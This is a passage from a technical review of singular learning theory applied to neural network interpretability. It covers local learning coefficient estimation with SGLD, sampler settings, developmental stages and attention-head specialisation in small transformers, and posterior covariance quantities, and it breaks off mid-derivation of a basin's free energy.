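Another difficulty is that the trained weights come from an optimiser, not from the posterior. *You Are What You Eat* (2025), a position paper that recommends SLT as a guide to networks' internal structure, concedes that the weights found by stochastic gradient descent need not be the most probable ones. This is a serious gap in any argument about which structures the posterior prefers, but it matters much less in a study of one network. In such a study, sampling perturbs the weights, moving them further in directions where the loss rises less, and the result describes the network however little posterior mass its basin holds.

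In *Susceptibilities for Neural Networks Learning from Physical Data*, Hitchcock, Delaney and colleagues (2026) construct a localised posterior, which they call the network's "local Bayesian model", at many points along a training run. They then measure how the average loss over each posterior's samples responds to a small change in the data distribution.

### Why not sample the whole posterior?

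Hitchcock and Hoogland also have a practical reason for preferring local sampling. Researchers studying posterior samplers have mostly examined whether the samplers visit enough minima, and rarely whether they explore the surroundings of one minimum correctly. Hitchcock and Hoogland doubt that SGLD and its relatives, the samplers that need little enough compute for large networks, can visit enough minima at all.

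The published proofs that SGLD converges to the whole posterior assume a limit on how fast the gradient of the log-posterior grows with distance, commonly no faster than linearly. Hitchcock and Hoogland show that deep linear networks, which multiply several weight matrices together with no nonlinearity, violate this linear limit. With N layers, the loss is a polynomial of degree 2N, so with two or more layers its gradient grows at least cubically. Earlier work had proved that a full-data version of SGLD with a fixed step size diverges when the gradient grows faster than linearly.

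For example, the chain can diverge on a single weight w with loss w⁴. Without noise, a step with step size η takes w to w − 2ηnβw³. If |w| exceeds 1/√(ηnβ), the step overshoots zero and lands farther away on the other side, so the next step is larger still and the chain diverges.

The same example shows why local sampling might still work. Lau and colleagues used η = 2 × 10⁻⁸ and nβ of about 72,400 for their largest deep linear networks. With these values, the region where the sampler becomes unstable on the w⁴ loss begins at |w| = 26, while the posterior is only about 0.06 wide. A chain that starts at the minimum is extremely unlikely to reach that region in any practical run.

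This is an argument against certain samplers. HMC doesn't diverge in this way because it rejects bad steps, but it needs far more compute. Hitchcock and Hoogland also don't have a proof that local sampling works. They describe its apparent success as an open theoretical problem and test samplers on networks whose local geometry is known exactly. They could not use predictive scores for this test, because a sampler can predict well while misrepresenting the shape of the basin.

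### How volume shrinks near a minimum

The geometry they test is the rate at which volume shrinks near a minimum. Let L(w) be the population loss, which averages over the distribution that the data come from, where Lₙ(w) averages over the n training examples. Take a minimum w∗ and a neighbourhood B in which no weights do better. The volume of nearly optimal weights is

V(ε) = volume of {w in B : L(w) ≤ L(w∗) + ε}.

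Watanabe's theory gives its behaviour as the tolerance ε goes to zero:

V(ε) ≈ c ε^λ (−log ε)^(m−1).

The exponent λ is the local learning coefficient (LLC), and the whole number m is its multiplicity. When m = 1, the logarithm drops out and V(ε) is a plain power of ε. Lau and colleagues also express λ in bits. Each time the tolerance halves, specifying weights that meet it takes about λ more bits.

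A few toy loss functions show what λ and m measure. In those with two parameters, u and v each range from −1 to 1.

| Loss | V(ε) | λ | m | Half the number of parameters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| w² | 2ε^(1/2) | 1/2 | 1 | 1/2 |
| w⁴ | 2ε^(1/4) | 1/4 | 1 | 1/2 |
| u² + v² | πε | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| (u + v)² | 4ε^(1/2) − ε | 1/2 | 1 | 1 |
| u²v² | ε^(1/2) (4 − 2 log ε) | 1/2 | 2 | 1 |

The first two rows extend the earlier comparison of w² and w⁴ to any tolerance. The interval for w⁴ shrinks more slowly, so its λ is smaller.

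If the two duplicated units have outgoing weights u and v and the target is zero, the loss is (u + v)². The nearly optimal weights form a diagonal strip. Only the width of the strip depends on ε, so the second parameter adds nothing to λ.

For u²v², the nearly optimal weights form a cross with arms along both axes. Writing s = √ε, the condition is |uv| ≤ s, and the area is

4 (s + ∫ₛ¹ (s/u) du) = 4s (1 − log s).

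The logarithm comes from the cross's long arms, which get thinner away from the centre. At ε = 10⁻⁴, the cross has an area of 0.224 and the diagonal strip 0.040. At ε = 10⁻⁸, the strip is 100 times smaller but the cross is only 55 times smaller. Fitting a plain power of ε to those two cross areas gives an exponent of 0.43, although λ is exactly 1/2.

The table follows a general rule. When the loss is a product of even powers, each variable with exponent 2k has the ratio 1/(2k). The smallest ratio is λ, and m is the number of variables that share it. Other losses need a change of variables first. For example, substituting v = us turns u² + v² into u²(1 + s²). Since this substitution stretches areas by a factor of |u|, the ratio for u rises from 1/2 to (1 + 1)/2 = 1, as in the table. A theorem by Heisuke Hironaka guarantees that a suitable change of variables exists for any analytic loss, which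 is also why λ is always rational.

Nobody can carry out this change of variables for a typical large network, but a few families have exact answers. Cullen, Estan-Ruiz and colleagues (2026), in *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory*, derive one for two-layer networks whose hidden units square their input. With K hidden units, d inputs and p outputs, a typical solution has

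λ = K(d + p − 1)/2,

until K becomes so large that extra units add no new functions. Each unit has d + p weights, so half the parameter count would be K(d + p)/2. The difference is one direction per unit, because scaling a unit's incoming weights up and its outgoing weights down leaves the function unchanged.

### Parameter counts and flatness

Regular models always have λ = d/2, where d is the number of parameters. For singular models, Cullen and colleagues interpret 2λ as the effective number of dimensions around a solution, which can be much smaller than d. Barajas-Solano (2026), in *Statistical Learning Analysis of Physics-Informed Neural Networks*, estimated λ at about 9.5 for a network with thousands of weights that solves a heat equation.

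*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, describes the LLC as a measure of a network's effective local complexity. This can differ from how complicated a function is to describe. Lau and colleagues show the difference with a single-weight model, f(x, w) = w⁸f₁(x) + (1 − w⁸)f₂(x), where f₁ is the identity function and f₂ is a random lookup table. The model computes f₁ at w = 1, where λ = 1/2, and f₂ at w = 0, where the loss grows as w¹⁶ and λ = 1/16. The lookup table is far more complicated to describe but has the lower λ, because λ measures how precisely this model must set its weight to compute a function. Lau and colleagues call the example contrived and suspect that the two kinds of complexity may be closer in real networks.

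Another common way to compare minima is by flatness, usually computed from the Hessian H, the matrix of second derivatives. When H is invertible, V(ε) is proportional to ε^(d/2)/√det H, so the curvature affects the constant factor but not the exponent. Like the Laplace approximation, this formula fails when H is singular.

Flatness can also differ between weight settings that compute the same function. Take a network that computes w₂w₁x and should output x, with loss (w₁w₂ − 1)². The settings (w₁, w₂) = (1, 1) and (10, 0.1) both output exactly x. At these minima, the second derivative of the loss in the direction of greatest curvature is 2(w₁² + w₂²), which is 4 at the first setting and about 200 at the second. The second minimum is therefore about 50 times sharper by this measure, but the local learning coefficient λ is 1/2 at both.

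Lau and colleagues prove that λ doesn't change under any smooth, invertible change of variables. Near w∗, such a change scales volumes by a factor that stays between two positive constants, so it can alter c but not the exponent. The proof requires ε to go to zero, so the volume at any fixed tolerance can still change.

### Estimating the coefficient

Lau and colleagues estimate λ without computing a volume. Their procedure has six steps:

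1. Choose w∗, usually the weights at the end of training.
2. Add the Gaussian pull towards w∗, with a localisation strength γ.
3. Set β = 1/log n.
4. Run SGLD on the resulting localised posterior, starting at w∗.
5. Record the batch loss at every step, discard the early part of the run, and average the rest. This average estimates E[Lₙ(w)].
6. Compute λ̂ = nβ(E[Lₙ(w)] − Lₙ(w∗)).

The gradient calculation already produces the batch loss, so each sample costs about as much as one step of ordinary training.

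The last formula multiplies the average rise in the loss by nβ. To see why this gives the volume exponent, take one weight whose loss is quadratic,

Lₙ(w) = Lₙ(w∗) + (h/2)(w − w∗)²,

and leave out the pull for now. The tempered posterior is then proportional to exp(−(nβh/2)(w − w∗)²), which is a Gaussian with variance 1/(nβh). The average rise in the loss is

(h/2) × 1/(nβh) = 1/(2nβ),

and multiplying by nβ gives 1/2, the correct λ. The curvature h cancels. In a steeper basin the samples stay closer to the centre, by exactly enough to keep the average rise the same.

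Degenerate minima work the same way. If V(ε) = cε^λ, the volume of weights whose excess loss lies between ε and ε + dε is cλε^(λ−1) dε. The posterior multiplies this volume by exp(−nβε), so the excess loss of a sample follows a gamma distribution with mean λ/(nβ). Multiplying the mean by nβ gives λ.

A multiplicity above 1 slows the convergence. Cai (2026), in *Noise-Debiased Thermodynamic Variance for Local Learning Coefficient Probes*, used w² and u²v² as test cases, with nβ = 10,000 and a pull of strength 0.25. For u²v², even perfect sampling at these settings gives λ̂ = 0.43 instead of 1/2, and increasing nβ to a million would raise it only to 0.45.

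The gamma distribution also has variance λ/(nβ)², so (nβ)² times the variance of the loss is a second estimate of λ. Cai develops this version, which doesn't need the value of Lₙ(w∗). Random variation between batches inflates the variance, and Cai corrects for this by evaluating several batches at the same weights.

The choice β = 1/log n comes from a theorem of Watanabe's, under which the average of nLₙ at that temperature matches the free energy to leading order. A regular model with d parameters shows why β has to fall as n grows. Suppose w∗ is the true optimum. The minimum of the training loss lies lower by d/(2n) on average, because it also fits the noise in the data. The estimator then gives

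nβ (d/(2nβ) − d/(2n)) = (d/2)(1 − β).

At β = 1 the estimate is zero, which is useless. At β = 1/log n with 50,000 examples, it is 9% too low, and the error fades as n grows. If w∗ is the minimum of the training loss, as researchers usually intend, the second term disappears. This fits with Lau and colleagues' observation that using the same data for training and estimation did no visible harm in deep linear networks.

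### What the settings control

The **localisation strength γ** determines which directions count. With the pull included, the variance in the quadratic example falls to 1/(nβh + γ), and the estimate becomes

λ̂ = ½ × nβh/(nβh + γ).

Directions much steeper than γ/(nβ) contribute nearly 1/2 each, and much flatter ones contribute almost nothing. According to *Structure Development in List-Sorting Transformers* (2025), the sampled region should be large enough to capture the volume of the minimum but small enough to exclude neighbouring minima. Lau and colleagues recommend keeping γ between 1 and 10 when sampling goes wrong, since a strong localising pull can outweigh the loss.

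The **inverse temperature β**, multiplied by n, determines how easily the sampler crosses a ridge. If the loss on the ridge is 0.01 above the basin floor, the density there is lower by a factor of about 10²⁰ at nβ = 4,600, but only 20 at nβ = 300. At the lower value, the chain can cross into another basin unless a strong pull holds it back. A low nβ also allows samples that perform badly. By the definition of λ̂, an estimate of 1,000 at nβ = 300 means that the samples' average loss is 3.3 above that of the trained network, whereas guessing at random among ten classes gives a total loss of only 2.3.

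The **step size η** has an upper limit set by the steepest direction. In a quadratic basin, the chain diverges if η(nβh + γ) exceeds 4, and below that limit the finite step still spreads the samples a little too widely. Lau and colleagues therefore warn that too large an η can cause overestimates. As a check, they compute how often a sampler that corrects its numerical errors would have accepted their steps, and aim for 90 to 95%, but they don't reject any steps.

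The **chain length** must be long enough for the flattest directions that matter to settle. A direction with curvature h needs about 2/(η(nβh + γ)) steps. A chain that stops earlier hasn't spread out fully and gives too low an estimate. Lau and colleagues advise lengthening the run until the recorded loss stops rising, and they warn that even a slow upward drift can mean a serious underestimate.

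These settings vary widely. *Patterning in Practice* (2026) applies the same sampler to a reward model (a network that scores another model's answers) built on Google's language model Gemma 2 9B. It uses the samples to measure susceptibilities, the responses to changes in the data described earlier, rather than to estimate λ. The table compares its settings with those of two of Lau and colleagues' experiments. The last two columns follow from the quadratic example.

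| Network | nβ | γ | Step size | Curvature at which the pull halves a direction's contribution | Steps before the pull takes effect in a flat direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deep linear networks, about 100 million weights | 72,400 | 1 | 2 × 10⁻⁸ | 0.00001 | 100 million |
| ResNet18, an image classifier | 4,600 | 1 | 2 × 10⁻⁷ | 0.0002 | 10 million |
| Gemma 2 9B reward model | 300 | 50,000 | 1 × 10⁻⁷ | 170 | 400 |

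The deep linear runs lasted 50,000 steps and the ResNet18 runs about 3,000, so the pull toward the trained weights had almost no effect in their flat directions. Step size and chain length limited the samples' movement to roughly 0.03 per weight. Chain length also set a much higher curvature threshold than γ did, since directions with curvature below about 0.03 in the deep linear networks, or 0.7 in ResNet18, did not have time to settle. In the Gemma runs, the pull became the main constraint within a few hundred steps and held each weight within about 0.005 of its trained value. An nβ of 300 is what the rule β = 1/log n gives for about 2,300 examples.

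No rule covers such cases, so researchers calibrate the sampling settings. *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution* (2025) first looked for settings that reproduced the known λ of deep linear networks. It then used the samples to estimate how much each training example influenced the network, and compared these estimates with the effect of retraining without that example. The published comparison uses the settings that gave the highest correlation, which makes the method look better. However, the correlation changed smoothly as the settings varied.

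*Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random* (2025) criticises the Gaussian pull as "ad-hoc" and SGLD for needing many passes through the data. Its method estimates the local volume directly from a few samples. The method can also define the region by how much the network's predictions change instead of by the loss, so it applies to networks that are not near a minimum.

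### Where practice departs from the theory

Watanabe's theorem, as Hitchcock and Hoogland state it, applies to a local minimum w∗ of the population loss, inside a bounded neighbourhood where no weights have lower loss. It also requires w∗ to be at least as degenerate as any other minimum in the neighbourhood. For example, the loss u²v⁴ behaves like u² near the point (0, 1), so λ = 1/2 there. But in a neighbourhood that includes the origin, λ = 1/4, and a sampler that explored all of it would estimate that value instead. Under these and some technical conditions, λ̂ is correct on average in the limit of large n, for any β equal to a constant divided by log n.

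Training rarely ends at an exact minimum, and researchers often apply the estimator to networks that are still learning. Cai works out the effect for a loss with constant gradient g. The samples drift downhill until the localising pull stops them, and the estimate is −(nβ)²‖g‖²/γ. With nβ = 4,600, γ = 1 and a gradient of only 0.001, that is −21, even though the loss has no curvature. The variance version gives +21, which is also produced by the slope. Barajas-Solano found small and sometimes negative values early in training and attributed them to this effect. *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (2026), which applies the estimator to agents that learn from rewards, interprets the result as an LLC only near a local minimum.

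The Gaussian pull replaces the bounded neighbourhood. Lau and colleagues prove that their average matches the free energy of the Gaussian version to leading order, but they have not proved that the Gaussian version has the same λ as the bounded one. They conjecture that it does for suitable γ, and their experiments so far are consistent with this.

The data may not meet the technical conditions either. One condition requires all the best weight settings in the neighbourhood to make the same predictions. This holds automatically when some setting of the network can reproduce the true data distribution, as in experiments where another network of the same kind generates the labels. Lau and colleagues say it is unclear how reasonable the assumption is for real data.

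Because n is finite and nβ is often a free choice, the result describes the loss at a particular scale. Cai therefore treats the localisation radius as part of what the estimator measures, and reserves the name λ for the limit. The true λ for ResNet18 is unknown, so Lau and colleagues compare estimates made with the same settings and don't rely on their absolute size.

However, a comparison can be unfair even with identical settings. The minima of (w₁w₂ − 1)² at (1, 1) and (10, 0.1) compute the same function and have the same λ, 1/2. With γ/(nβ) at 0.0002, as in the ResNet18 experiments, a fully settled chain would give an estimate close to 1/2 for both. With the ratio used for Gemma, the quadratic formula gives about 0.01 for the first and 0.27 for the second.

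## What measurements around one trained network have found

Small transformers are good for testing whether the loss around a network's weights reflects how the network works. A transformer, the type of network behind current language models, reads text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and predicts the next one. Its attention heads carry information from earlier tokens to later ones. Researchers already knew from other methods what some of the heads in small transformers do, so they could compare the geometry of the loss with a known mechanism.

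### Stages in the training of a language model

In *Loss Landscape Degeneracy and Stagewise Development in Transformers*, Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2024) trained a language model with about 3 million weights on part of the Pile, a large public collection of text. The model was a transformer with two layers of attention heads, without the usual fully connected layers. They saved its weights at many points during training and estimated the LLC at each.

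Each estimate came from 20 SGLD chains of 200 steps. The chains used the same random noise and batches at every point, which made the curve smoother. Hoogland and colleagues then smoothed it further and looked for plateaus, where the estimate briefly stopped changing relative to the logarithm of training time. They treated the plateaus as boundaries between stages and looked for changes in the model's behaviour and internal structure within each stage.

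| Stage | Training steps | Change in test loss | Change in LLC estimate | What changed in the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LM1 | 0 to 900 | −2.33 | +26.4 | It learned which token usually follows the current one |
| LM2 | 900 to 6,500 | −1.22 | +22.5 | It began to use the positions of tokens and learned common sequences of three and four tokens |
| LM3 | 6,500 to 8,500 | −0.18 | −1.57 | Two first-layer heads attended more to the previous token |
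| LM4 | 8,500 to 17,000 | −0.40 | +8.62 | Two second-layer heads learned to find earlier occurrences of the current token |
| LM5 | 17,000 to 50,000 | −0.34 | +1.77 | Nothing significant found |

They measured each change separately from the LLC. For LM1, they compared the model's predictions with the actual frequencies of token pairs in the training data. The match was closest around the end of the stage, when the model's score was only 0.3 nats above the best possible value. (A nat is the unit of log-loss with natural logarithms.) For LM2, they set the model's position information to zero, which made almost no difference to the predictions until about step 900 but made them worse from then on.

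During LM3 and LM4, the model formed an induction circuit, a mechanism described in earlier research that lets a model repeat a pattern from earlier in the text. If the name "Dursley" has appeared once and the model then reads its first pieces again, the circuit helps it predict the last piece. The circuit needs a head in the first layer that attends to the previous token and a head in the second layer, called an induction head, that uses this information to find the earlier occurrence. Hoogland and colleagues tested the heads on 10,000 sequences of random tokens, where knowledge of real text could not help. They also compared the model's loss on the 500th token of a text with its loss on the 50th. During LM4, later tokens became easier to predict relative to earlier ones, as expected if the model had started using the circuit.

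The stages and the changes match only roughly. Attention to the previous token rose during both LM3 and LM4, and the heads of the induction circuit had already started to read and write the same internal directions during LM2. A search through a long stretch of training will also usually find something that changed, although it found nothing in LM5. The induction circuit is better evidence of a match, because researchers had described it before anyone estimated this model's LLC.

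### A second network, where the coefficient falls

Hoogland and colleagues repeated the study on a transformer with about 50,000 weights, which learned to do linear regression from examples in its input. Each input sequence contained (x, y) pairs generated by a noisy linear rule, and the network had to predict y for the next x. The rule changed from one sequence to the next, so the network had to infer it from the pairs.

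In the first 1,000 steps, the LLC estimate rose by 21.4 and the network learned to predict roughly zero every time, which is the best prediction that ignores the examples. By step 40,000, the estimate had risen by another 149 and the network had learned to use the examples. The estimate then fell by 12.3 by step 126,000 and by another 44.1 by step 320,000, before rising by 3.56 in a last stage with no significant changes.

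During the two stages in which the LLC estimate fell, the test loss improved by only 0.07 and 0.05. The network became slightly better on typical inputs but worse on unusually large ones. Meanwhile, many of the weights in its final normalisation layer, which rescales the network's internal signals before the output, went to zero. When such a weight is zero, the output no longer depends on the signal it scales, so other weights that affect only that signal can change without affecting the output. Hoogland and colleagues conjecture that this explains part of the fall in the estimate. The reasoning is the same as for an idle ReLU unit, except that here the researchers noticed the fall first and then found a structural change that could have caused it.

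The theory that motivated the stage boundaries mainly describes transitions that lower the loss and raise the LLC. A fall in the LLC at constant loss would also lower the free energy, but Hoogland and colleagues consider fully explaining these stages an open problem.

The Hessian's trace and largest eigenvalues missed three of the four boundaries in the regression network. These measures depend mostly on the steepest directions, whereas the LLC estimate in a quadratic basin counts all sufficiently steep directions about equally. A similar count based on all the Hessian's eigenvalues might have found the boundaries too.

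### How far the stages generalise

Hoogland and colleagues trained five language models and five regression networks, each with different starting weights and data order. The LLC curves of all five language models had the first four stages, and in three of them the last stage split in two. All five regression networks had the same five stages. This is good evidence that the shape of the curve comes from the architecture, the data and the training procedure rather than from chance in a single run.

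The repeated training runs cover only the loss and LLC curves. The comparisons with behaviour and internal structure come from one main run in each setting, and Hoogland and colleagues say their interpretations of the stages are specific to those runs. They also don't claim that changes in degeneracy cause changes in behaviour. Both could have a common cause, such as the order in which gradient descent learns patterns in the data.

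The sampler's settings also affect what the language model's estimates mean. Hoogland and colleagues set nβ to m/log m, where m is the batch size rather than the data set size. With batches of 100, nβ is about 22, far below the values Lau and colleagues used. The estimate rose by a net 57.7 over training. Divided by 22, this means that sampling raised the loss by about 2.7 nats more at the end of training than at the beginning. Training had lowered the test loss by 4.5 nats, so sampling at the end of training undid more than half of that improvement, unless the earliest estimates were negative.

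Those samples are far from the near-optimal weights whose volume the true LLC describes. The curve is better read as measuring how well the network withstands a standard perturbation at each point in training. It can still be informative, because the settings stayed the same throughout and the plateaus recurred across seeds.

### Measuring one attention head at a time

An LLC for the whole network doesn't indicate which part of it is changing. Wang, Hoogland and colleagues (2024), in *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient*, studied the same kind of two-layer language model and restricted the estimator to one head at a time. They split the trained weights into v∗, the weights of one head, and u∗, all the others. They then held u∗ fixed and sampled v from

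p(v) ∝ exp(−nβ L′ₙ(u∗, v) − (γ/2) ‖v − v∗‖²),

where L′ₙ is the average loss on a data set of their choice. The estimate is the usual one, nβ times the average rise in L′ₙ. In practice, SGLD runs as before but updates only the weights of the chosen head. Wang and colleagues call the result a refined LLC. It can be weight-refined (one component, original data), data-refined (all weights, other data) or both.

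The refined coefficients of a network's parts don't add up to the coefficient of the whole. For the loss (u + v)², the LLC is 1/2 for both weights together, and also 1/2 for u alone or v alone. The parts sum to 1, more than the whole, because a change in one weight can cancel a change in the other only if both can move. For u²v² at the origin, the parts sum to less than the whole. If either weight stays at zero, the other has no effect on the loss, so each weight has an LLC of 0 while the pair has 1/2. A low value for one head therefore means that the loss hardly responds to changes in that head while the rest of the network stays fixed.

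Wang and colleagues sorted the heads into types by what they do. Some attend strongly to the previous token, some attend strongly to the current token, and some are induction heads. They called the rest multigram heads, because removing one mostly harms the prediction of multigrams, which are common sequences of tokens, sometimes with gaps. They then clustered the heads with the standard k-means algorithm, using only the curve of each head's weight-refined LLC over training, and the resulting groups matched the types.

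Second-layer heads with higher values tended to have memorised more multigrams, while those with lower values tended to follow simple rules, such as repeating an earlier pattern or matching brackets. This fits the intuition that a long list of special cases is more complex than a rule.

Wang and colleagues needed the whole curve to group the heads, because they could not confidently sort them using estimates that ignored how the heads had developed. They believe the estimates rank the heads in the right order, but do not claim that the absolute values are accurate. The network is small enough that some types have only one or two heads, so a match between two groupings is less surprising than it would be among hundreds of heads.

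### Changing the data

Researchers can use a refined LLC to study what kind of data a head is specialised for. Wang and colleagues correctly predicted how the values would change when they replaced ordinary text with computer code from GitHub. They expected lower values for multigram heads, since many of the sequences these heads had memorised are rare in code, and higher values for induction heads, because code repeats syntax and variable names.

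The test also distinguished the two induction heads, which Wang and colleagues label 1:6 and 1:7. At the end of training, the two heads had nearly the same weight-refined LLC on the original data, but 1:6 had a much higher value on code. This suggested that 1:6 had specialised in patterns common in code. To check, Wang and colleagues removed each head's contribution and looked for the tokens whose loss rose most. The tokens that depended on 1:6 involved punctuation and special characters more often than those that depended on 1:7.

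In this case the estimate led to a prediction, which they tested with an intervention that doesn't use the posterior. The test was qualitative, though, since it relied on looking at the most affected examples.

A network trained on mixed text is unlikely to be at a minimum of the loss on code, so the samples can drift toward lower loss and reduce the estimate, as they do in a network that is still learning. A low value can therefore mean either that the head has little to do with code or that the head could easily improve on code.

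Wang and colleagues include some analysis of networks trained from other seeds. These networks can be used to replicate results about types of head but not about a particular head, because induction heads may form in other positions in another run, or divide the work between them differently. The statement that head 1:6 specialises in code therefore describes only one network.

### A circuit that nobody had described

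Wang and colleagues also used refined LLCs to look for cooperation between heads in different layers. A single head can predict simple multigrams, but more complex ones may need heads in both layers. If such cooperation develops, it might displace some of the simple patterns the heads learned earlier.

They tested this with data generated by a one-layer transformer, which contain only the simple patterns that such a model can learn. Early in training, each head's refined LLC on these data was close to its value on real text. From around LM3, the values on the generated data were lower than those on real text.

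Some of the largest relative falls were easy to explain, because the previous-token, current-token and induction heads had helped predict simple multigrams early on and had since developed other functions. The first-layer multigram heads also showed a large fall, but removing them still mainly harmed the prediction of multigrams. Wang and colleagues suspected that these heads had stopped handling some simple patterns and were now supplying information to the second-layer multigram heads.

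They checked this in three ways:

- They replaced a head's output with its average and recorded which predictions became worse. At step 8,500, doing this to the first-layer head 0:7 affected one set of multigrams. At the end of training, it affected closing brackets, which also depended on the second-layer head 1:5.
- They disturbed the output of the first-layer multigram heads only where it entered head 1:5. On sentences with nested brackets, this raised the loss from about the time at which they expected the change of role. On brackets that were not nested, the effect was small by the end of training.
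- They measured how strongly the heads' weights were aligned, so that one could read what another writes. The alignment between the multigram heads of the two layers fell during LM2 and rose again during LM4.

None of these three checks involves sampling, and all of them support the hypothesis. Hoogland and colleagues had suggested that the small fall in the whole model's LLC during LM3 might be related to interaction between heads, and a handover of this kind would be consistent with that suggestion. The evidence for the circuit itself comes from following individual heads through training, so anyone repeating the work on another network would first have to find the corresponding heads.

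### What the other statistics of the samples contain

The estimates so far summarise the localised posterior by the average loss of its samples. Each sample also has a separate loss on every example, and these losses can vary together or independently across samples. Hitchcock and Hoogland cite work by Baker, Gordon, Kreer, Adam and their colleagues that uses samplers to estimate local quantities other than the LLC. Three such quantities, susceptibilities, Bayesian influence functions and the loss kernel, are covariances under the localised posterior.

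They come from asking how the localised posterior would respond to slightly different data. Let f(w) be anything computed from the weights, such as a prediction or the loss on some input. Replace the loss Lₙ(w) with Lₙ(w) + hΔ(w), where h is a small number and Δ describes the change in the data. The average of f becomes

E_h[f] = ∫ f(w) e^(−nβhΔ(w)) p(w) dw / ∫ e^(−nβhΔ(w)) p(w) dw,

where p is the original localised posterior. Differentiating this fraction at h = 0 gives

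−nβ (E[fΔ] − E[f] E[Δ]) = −nβ Cov[f, Δ].

One set of samples from the original posterior is therefore enough to estimate the response to any small change in the data, without retraining. Here ℓᵢ(w) is the loss on example i. The three quantities differ in which f and Δ they use.

| Quantity | Formula | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Susceptibility | −nβ Cov[f, L′ₙ − Lₙ] | The response of f when the data shift slightly towards another distribution, whose loss is L′ₙ |
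| Bayesian influence function | −β Cov[f, ℓᵢ] | The response of f when training example i counts slightly more |
| Loss kernel | Cov[ℓᵢ, ℓⱼ] | How far the losses on examples i and j rise and fall together |

Dividing a susceptibility by nβ changes only its units. If f is the loss on example j, the influence of example i on f is −β times the loss kernel's entry for i and j. If that covariance is positive, giving more weight to one example would lower the loss on the other.

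The loss kernel also divides an estimate of the LLC among pairs of training examples. The total loss nLₙ is the sum of all the ℓᵢ, so its variance is the sum of the kernel over all pairs. Multiplying this variance by β² gives Cai's variance estimate of λ. Two networks with the same LLC can therefore have very different kernels.

### An example with two weights

Suppose that a model has two weights, u and v. On one kind of input its output is u, and on another kind it is v. There are three training examples, with squared-error losses:

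- A, on the first kind of input with target +1, has loss (u − 1)².
- B, on the first kind of input with target −1, has loss (u + 1)².
- C, on the second kind of input with target 0, has loss v².

A and B contradict each other, so the best compromise between them is u = 0, while v = 0 fits C best. The three losses add up to 2u² + v² + 2. With β = 1 and no localising term, the posterior is proportional to exp(−2u² − v²), so u and v are independent Gaussians with variances 1/4 and 1/2.

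For a Gaussian with mean zero and variance s, the variance of its square is 2s², and the square is uncorrelated with the variable itself. This is enough to compute the loss kernel:

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.125 | −0.875 | 0 |
| B | −0.875 | 1.125 | 0 |
| C | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |

The entry for A and B is negative because moving u towards one target moves it away from the other. The zeros occur because C depends on a different part of the model. The nine entries add up to 1, which is the LLC of a model with two quadratic directions.

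For an influence function, take f to be the output u. The influence of A on u is −Cov[u, ℓ_A] = 2 × 1/4 = 1/2, so counting A 10% more should move the output by about 0.05. Solving the problem again with the new weighting gives 0.1/2.1, or about 0.048.

We can compute a susceptibility by shifting the data towards examples like C. Taking f to be each weight's contribution to the average loss, 2u²/3 for u and v²/3 for v, gives susceptibilities of +1/6 for u and −1/3 for v. Under the shifted posterior, u varies more because fewer data constrain it, and v varies less. The signs therefore show which weight serves which kind of data. Refined LLCs gave similar information about heads when Wang and colleagues switched from ordinary text to code.

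The model fits C perfectly, so the gradient of C's loss is zero at the trained weights, and an estimate based only on gradients would set C's entry in the kernel to 0 instead of 0.5. The covariance includes the effect of curvature because the samples move away from the trained weights.

The size of those moves depends on the sampler's settings. Adding a pull of strength γ = 4 changes the entry for A and B from −0.875 to −0.47 but cuts the entry for C with itself from 0.5 to 0.06. The relative sizes of a loss kernel's entries therefore depend partly on γ, as LLC estimates do.

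### Testing the covariances

One way to test the derivation is to change the data, retrain the network and compare the result with the prediction. *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution* did this for influence estimates by leaving out individual training examples. Even with perfect sampling, the two could disagree, because the covariance describes how the posterior around w∗ would shift with its centre of localisation fixed, while a retrained network can end up in another basin. If the prediction holds even then, the local response must be similar in the two basins, at least for that quantity.

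The loss kernel makes it easier to compare networks trained from different seeds because its rows and columns stand for examples, not weights. A researcher can compare two networks' kernels entry by entry without first matching the networks' heads. Reordering a network's hidden units leaves its kernel unchanged, as long as the sampler treats all weights alike. The same is true of influence functions when f is a loss or a prediction. To compare susceptibilities that measure one component, a researcher still has to match components between networks.

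### Networks with billions of weights

Researchers have since applied these methods to much larger networks. Ji, Wang and Sun (2026) report in *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale* that the largest are the Pythia models studied by Urdshals and colleagues, with up to 6.9 billion weights, and a reward model with 9 billion. Pythia is a family of language models released with many checkpoints from training. The 6.9-billion-weight model has about 2,300 times as many weights as the language model in the stage study.

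Estimating the LLC takes less computation than one might expect. Hoogland and colleagues found that the computation grew roughly in proportion to the number of weights, whereas for the full Hessian it grows with the square of that number. Computing their main language-model curve took around 200 hours on one graphics processor. With fewer chains and Google's TPU processors, they reduced this to about 2 hours per training run.

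Results are harder to check in large models than in the two-layer models, where researchers knew what an induction head looks like and could test whether one had formed. Ji and colleagues point out that the applications to models with billions of weights had no independently identified mechanism to compare with. An LLC curve for a large model may well have clear plateaus, but without that comparison nobody can say which computation changed at each one.

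To interpret an estimate for a large model, a researcher also has to know how far the samples can move the weights and still describe the trained network. The estimate is also only worth computing if it measures something that the Fisher information, which people already use to judge how important a weight is, does not. Close to a trained network, the estimate is a function of the Fisher information plus corrections, so one has to compute both to find out whether the sampling adds anything.

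Checking whether a result is typical of training on the same data also takes a lot of compute at this size, because it requires training another network with billions of weights from a new random start. Rerunning the sampler with new noise takes relatively little, but it only tests the sampler.

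## Which basin the posterior favours, and whether training ends there

Sampling inside a single basin can't give that basin's posterior weight, which also depends on every other basin. The local learning coefficient λ helps compare basins because λ and the loss at the bottom of a basin together determine how the basin's mass changes as the data set grows.

### A basin's free energy

A basin's mass Z is the integral of φ(w) exp(−nLₙ(w)) over the basin, and its free energy F is −log Z. The integral is easy if we group the weights by their excess loss ε, which is how much their loss exceeds that of the best weights w∗.

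When the multiplicity is 1, differentiating the volume formula V(ε) ≈ cε^λ gives the volume between ε and ε + dε, cλε^(λ−1) dε, with each region counted in proportion to its prior density. The likelihood there is exp(−n(Lₙ(w∗) + ε)). Adding up the contributions gives

Z ≈ exp(−nLₙ(w∗)) ∫₀^∞ cλ ε^(λ−1) e^(−nε) dε = exp(−nLₙ(w∗)) c Γ(λ + 1) n^(−λ),

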